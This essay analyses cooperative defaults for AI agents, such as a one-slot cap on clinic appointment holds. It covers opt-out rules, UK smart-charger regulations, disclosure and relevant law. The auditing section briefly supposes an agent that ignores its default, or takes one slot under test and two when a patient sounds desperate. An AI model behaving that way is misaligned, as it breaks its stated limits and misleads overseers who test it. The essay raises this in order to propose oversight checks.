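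Agency law has long required a kind of disclosure to the other side, for the narrower purpose of establishing who is responsible for a transaction. Riedl and Desai explain that a seller who knows whom an agent represents can judge whether that person can pay. If a human agent hides that there is a client, the seller can hold the agent to the deal. A seller may also sue an agent who claims more authority than the client gave, if the seller loses money as a result. A clinic would need to know whom an agent represents to enforce any limit per patient, but it couldn't learn from this whether the agent will take more than its share.

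Online shops already get much of this information when a buyer uses a payment card. Riedl and Desai see more danger where no payment or proof of identity is needed, or where it comes late. This is often true of appointment holds, because a patient can usually reserve a slot without paying. A clinic that asked for a verified patient number before each hold could count the holds itself and would have little need to trust anybody's card.

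Where counting is harder, a promise can carry a penalty for breaking it. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* lists bonds and collateral, which people forfeit if they break an agreement, among the older ways of making a commitment believable. Suppose an agent that claims to be capped must leave a deposit, and the clinic catches half of all hidden second holds. If a second hold is worth 2 to the patient, the deposit has to be worth more than 4 to her to deter her from breaking the promise. If the clinic caught only one in ten, the deposit would have to exceed 20, and patients with little money might be unable to book at all.

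Disclosure can also make a cooperative agent easier to exploit. Suppose an agent is buying a used bicycle for a user who would pay up to $200, and its default is to settle halfway between its own opening offer and the seller's asking price. The agent offers $100. A seller who doesn't know about the default asks $160, and they settle at $130. A seller who has read about the default asks $200 and gets $150, so the disclosure costs the user $20 even though the agent behaves the same way.

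The clinic's cap is safer to reveal. A spare hold is worth 2 to the fourth patient whether or not the other three hold back, so learning about their caps gives him no new reason to take one. But at a fishing lake, an agent that knows the others will leave fish behind gains more by taking a large catch early. A company should decide separately for each default what to tell the other side. It can announce that its agents obey queues and caps, and keep its users' bargaining limits private. A conditional rule such as "we share with agents that share" is also fairly safe to announce, because a greedy agent gains nothing from knowing it.

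An agent's default may not stay secret even if the agent doesn't disclose it. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* cites research that found persistent stylistic fingerprints in the outputs of different AI systems. If a seller's agent recognises the brand of a buyer's agent from its writing, it can look up that brand's published defaults. A company that publishes a soft bargaining default to satisfy its own customers therefore also reveals it to sellers.

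### Rules for leaving a default

Opting out can take one tap or a ten-minute form, and the choice between them may affect the clinic's queue as much as the default does. In *Regulating Opt-Out*, Ayres (2012) argues that legal scholars have written hundreds of articles on which default to set and too little on how people should be able to replace it. He calls the conditions for replacing a default "altering rules". In American sales law, for instance, goods normally come with an implied promise that they are of ordinary quality, or "merchantable". A seller can disclaim that promise with a clause that mentions merchantability, or by offering the goods "with all faults", but a vaguer phrase may not work.

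An agent needs altering rules too, because its user speaks to it in ordinary language. Someone must decide whether "I really need to be seen this week" lifts the cap or whether the patient has to write "hold two slots". Ayres calls an altering rule "tailored" if different people must do different things to get the same result. His example is a Thai restaurant that seems to make him use more, and different, words than its Asian customers to get spicy food. An agent that judges messages by their tone could easily do something similar, lifting the cap for patients who write fluently and urgently while holding others to one slot. Requiring fixed words would treat patients more equally, if the company tells everyone what the words are. The company also has to word the opt-out carefully for the model, because permissive wording can weaken a default before any user asks to opt out.

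Ayres gives two broad reasons to depart from the simplest policy, which is to make leaving a default as easy as possible. First, people make mistakes, so a rule can require clear wording, a short test or a stated reason before a change takes effect. Second, leaving a default can harm outsiders, so lawmakers may use what Ayres calls "impeding" altering rules, which deliberately discourage some people from leaving. The result is a sticky default, which is between an ordinary default and a compulsory rule. He proposes it for cases where the choice harms others, but not enough to justify banning it.

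This distinction separates two defaults that companies might otherwise treat alike. A patient who lifts the cap takes 3 from the other patients, so it is defensible to make the cap somewhat hard to lift. A shopper who turns off an automatic $1 donation harms nobody, so one tap should be enough. Making it harder would only collect more donations from people who don't want to give.

### Four ways out of the one-slot cap

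Suppose 100 patients use capped agents at 25 clinics, with four patients at each. A spare slot has a value of 2 for 80 of them and 5 for the other 20, whose shifts keep changing. Each spare hold still reduces the total benefit to the other patients at that clinic by 3. The best result is for only the 20 shift workers to place spare holds, which leaves the patients 40 better off in total than if nobody placed them.

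Now suppose every patient knows about the cap and lifts it whenever a spare slot is worth more to her than the effort of lifting it. That effort counts as a loss, measured on the same scale as the value of the slots.

| How a patient lifts the cap | Who places a spare hold | Total for all 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
| She can't | Nobody | 0 |
| One click that lasts, with almost no effort | Everyone | −40 |
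| A request for each booking, effort 0.5 | Everyone | −90 |
| A long form for each booking, effort 2.5 | The 20 shift workers | −10 |
| A stated reason, effort 0.5 if true and 2.5 if invented | The 20 shift workers | +30 |

A one-click opt-out best respects patients' choices, but it leaves no spare slots. Requiring a request for every booking is even worse, because the small effort deters nobody and patients waste it while the slots still run out. A long form deters the 80 patients who have little need for a spare slot, but it takes so much effort from the shift workers that the group would be better off with a compulsory cap. Someone would receive a fee, whereas nobody benefits from the effort of opting out.

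The stated reason works because giving it takes less effort for people who have one. A shift worker can tap "my shifts may change" in a second, while someone who works regular hours has to lie. If lying takes patients no more effort than telling the truth, the effort is 0.5 for everyone and the total falls to −90 again. The clinic could ask for a copy of the rota, but then patients would have to hand over more private information to get a spare appointment.

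A one-click exit can work well when inertia keeps most people from using it. If only 8 of the 80 patients and 10 of the 20 shift workers ever use it, the total is +12, which is better than a compulsory cap. The same exit can fail once a popular video explains how to find it, so a company can't assume that the exit it tested in the first month will suit the queue a year later.

If patients must request spare slots for each booking, the permission expires, a benefit that doesn't show up in the arithmetic for a single day. A patient who clicks once during a chaotic month may forget the setting and go on holding spare slots long after her shifts settle down. If she has to ask each time, her agent returns to one slot when she stops asking. The company could get much of this benefit with less bother by letting a single click last for a month.

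Lawmakers can also slow down opting out. Willis considers rules that would make people spend some time in the default before leaving it, or delay the benefits of opting out. At the clinic, the cap might lift 24 hours after the patient asks. This would deter people who opt out in a moment of irritation, but it would also delay a nurse who needs to opt out today because her hospital changed her shifts this morning. Willis also considers a rule that would prohibit firms from treating customers differently because they have kept the default. That would stop a booking company from giving capped patients slower service to push them to opt out.

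### A default written into British law

The law already prescribes a cooperative default for some electric car chargers. If most owners plug in when they get home, their cars add to the evening peak in electricity demand. *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021) apply to most private chargers sold for homes and workplaces in Great Britain since 30 June 2022, but not to public chargers or the most powerful ones.

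A charger must come with preset charging hours outside the peak, which the regulations define as 8am to 11am and 4pm to 10pm on weekdays. When an owner first uses the charger, it must let them accept, remove or change the preset hours. The owner can also change the hours later, or override them to charge a car immediately. A charger sold with an agreement to adjust charging to the needs of the electricity system, such as a tariff with cheaper power at night, can follow that agreement instead, but the owner must still be able to override it.

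Scheduling charging for off-peak hours could itself cause sudden jumps in demand. If a cheap tariff begins at midnight and 100,000 cars start charging at 7 kilowatts each, demand rises by 700 megawatts at once. Sudden jumps or drops in demand could destabilise the grid, according to the Office for Product Safety and Standards' *Complying with the Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2022). The regulations therefore add a random delay of up to 10 minutes whenever charging starts or its rate changes. Spread evenly over that time, the same cars would add 70 megawatts a minute. Chargers must also be capable of a delay of up to 30 minutes, in case future rules require it.

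The delay is much like the clinic's cap. A single owner gains nothing by waiting, and one impatient owner does no noticeable harm, but everybody would suffer if all the cars started charging together. Moving to off-peak hours is less of a sacrifice, because owners whose tariffs are lower then also save money.

An owner can permanently remove the preset hours. The regulations also let her cancel the random delay each time it occurs, but they contain no provision for turning it off permanently. This difference makes sense because someone who works nights may have good reason never to want the preset hours, while hardly anyone needs to avoid a ten-minute wait every day. In both cases, the charger must refuse an override that could endanger someone.

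The Office for Product Safety and Standards says the prompt at first use is there so that owners understand the default settings and stay in control of their charging. According to its guidance, an owner who changes electricity supplier may have to set her charging hours again in the new supplier's app. A patient who moved to another booking agent would have the same problem, whichever setting she had chosen.

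The early results are mixed. The consultancies Ricardo and Thinks Insight & Strategy interviewed owners and firms in 2023 for the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Smart Charging Process Evaluation* (2024). Most household owners who didn't use the smart features hadn't engaged with them, and few had overridden them. Many owners preferred to "set it and forget it". Households were barely aware of the regulations, and one owner asked whether a smart charger was one with an app. Once the interviewers had explained the rules, most people supported them. Some businesses that operate around the clock considered off-peak charging impractical.

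The consultancies treat this lack of engagement partly as a failure, because owners were missing possible savings. For the grid, though, an owner who forgets about the preset hours may be ideal, because her car keeps charging at night. The interviews can't show how often this happened, since the sample was small and chosen for variety, and the consultancies left the effect on peak demand for later research. The low awareness suggests that a prompt at first use may satisfy the law but leave little impression on owners.

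### Checking that the product matches the promise

The charger rules also offer a model for the third audience, the public. Every charger must come with a statement of compliance signed by or for the seller. The seller must also have a technical file that describes in plain English how the charger meets each requirement, includes any relevant test reports and identifies the software version at the time of sale. Sellers must give a copy of the file to any buyer who asks and keep a register of sales for ten years. In the draft put before Parliament, *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* give the government powers to investigate sellers and impose civil penalties, and require it to publish a review within five years.

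An AI company could publish a similar file for a cooperative default. It would contain the exact instruction the model receives, the words or clicks that lift the cap, the test results and the date of every change. The version would matter more than it does for a charger, because a company can replace the model behind an agent overnight, and the new model may respond differently to the same instruction.

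Records of what agents did would add a stronger check. Suppose a company announces that its agents hold one slot by default, and reports that users had lifted the cap in 100 of 1,000 bookings. The clinics' records show 120 bookings with a second hold. By the company's count, at most 100 of them came from users who had lifted the cap, so in at least 20 cases the agent ignored its default or the company miscounted. Finding this discrepancy doesn't require access to the model, but the clinics and the company must count the same bookings.

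Even the charger rules relied heavily on what sellers reported about themselves. In early 2023, manufacturers reported that over 90% of the models on the market had the required features, leaving aside the security requirements. Some sellers were still allowed to sell non-compliant chargers while they worked towards meeting the rules. A random delay is also far easier to test than an agent's restraint. An inspector can plug in a car twenty times and write down when it starts charging, but an agent might take only one appointment slot in a test and then take two when a patient sounds desperate.

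### What more general laws require

Laws on AI, data and consumer protection apply to some parts of a cooperative default, but they were written for other problems and don't settle the central question it raises.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. A clinic receptionist who takes a call from a booking agent should therefore learn that the caller is a machine. The duty protects people, so it doesn't help when the agent deals only with the clinic's software. The article also doesn't require the agent to reveal whether it limits itself to one appointment slot.

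Cooperative defaults can conflict with data protection law. Article 25 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to ensure that, by default, they process only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. A cap on holds raises no difficulty, because an agent needs no extra information to leave a slot alone. Sharing users' diaries by default so that patients can swap appointments efficiently is much harder to defend, because the company would have to show that booking one patient's appointment requires showing her diary to other people's agents. It would be safer for the company to ask each patient before sharing her diary.

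The EU's Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate people or otherwise seriously impair their ability to choose freely. It allows for official guidance on specific practices, including repeatedly asking users to reconsider a choice and making a service harder to leave than to join. A booking firm that asked the patient at every appointment whether she would like to lift her cap would be engaging in the first practice. Ayres's impeding rules conflict with the spirit of the second. A company that made the cap hard to lift could argue that it was protecting the queue, but a regulator might still see an unfair obstacle. The ban may not apply to booking agents, because the Act uses "online platform" for services that publish their users' content, such as marketplaces and social networks.

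The same Act requires platforms to explain the main criteria they use to recommend content, and very large platforms must offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling the user. This is close to what users of cooperative agents might want, which is a published default and a guaranteed alternative. But these rules cover how a platform ranks what people see, and an agent doesn't rank anything when it leaves a slot free.

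American and British consumer law covers more of what a company tells its customers. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices, and Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 prohibits misleading statements and the omission of important information that affects a purchase. A company that advertises an agent that "always gets you the best available appointment" but ships it with an undisclosed cap could face a complaint under either law. Unfairness under the American law also depends on whether consumers could reasonably have avoided a substantial injury, and whether benefits to consumers or competition outweigh it. A visible opt-out helps the company on the first point, and the gains to other patients may help it on the second.

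None of these general provisions specifies when an agent may give up something of its user's to benefit strangers, or how easily the user must be able to stop it. The charger regulations cover both, but only for one product and one shared resource. Elsewhere, a company that ships a cooperative default mostly has to set its own standard.

A voluntary standard can still have legal value. Riedl and Desai point to eBay, which built an anti-counterfeiting system that no law required and spent almost $20 million a year on trust and safety. That system helped eBay win when the jeweller Tiffany sued it. They suggest that AI companies could likewise reduce their liability by adopting good practice before courts or legislators impose it. If a company had recorded why it chose the cap, told patients about it and counted how often its agents broke it, it could use this as evidence in court.
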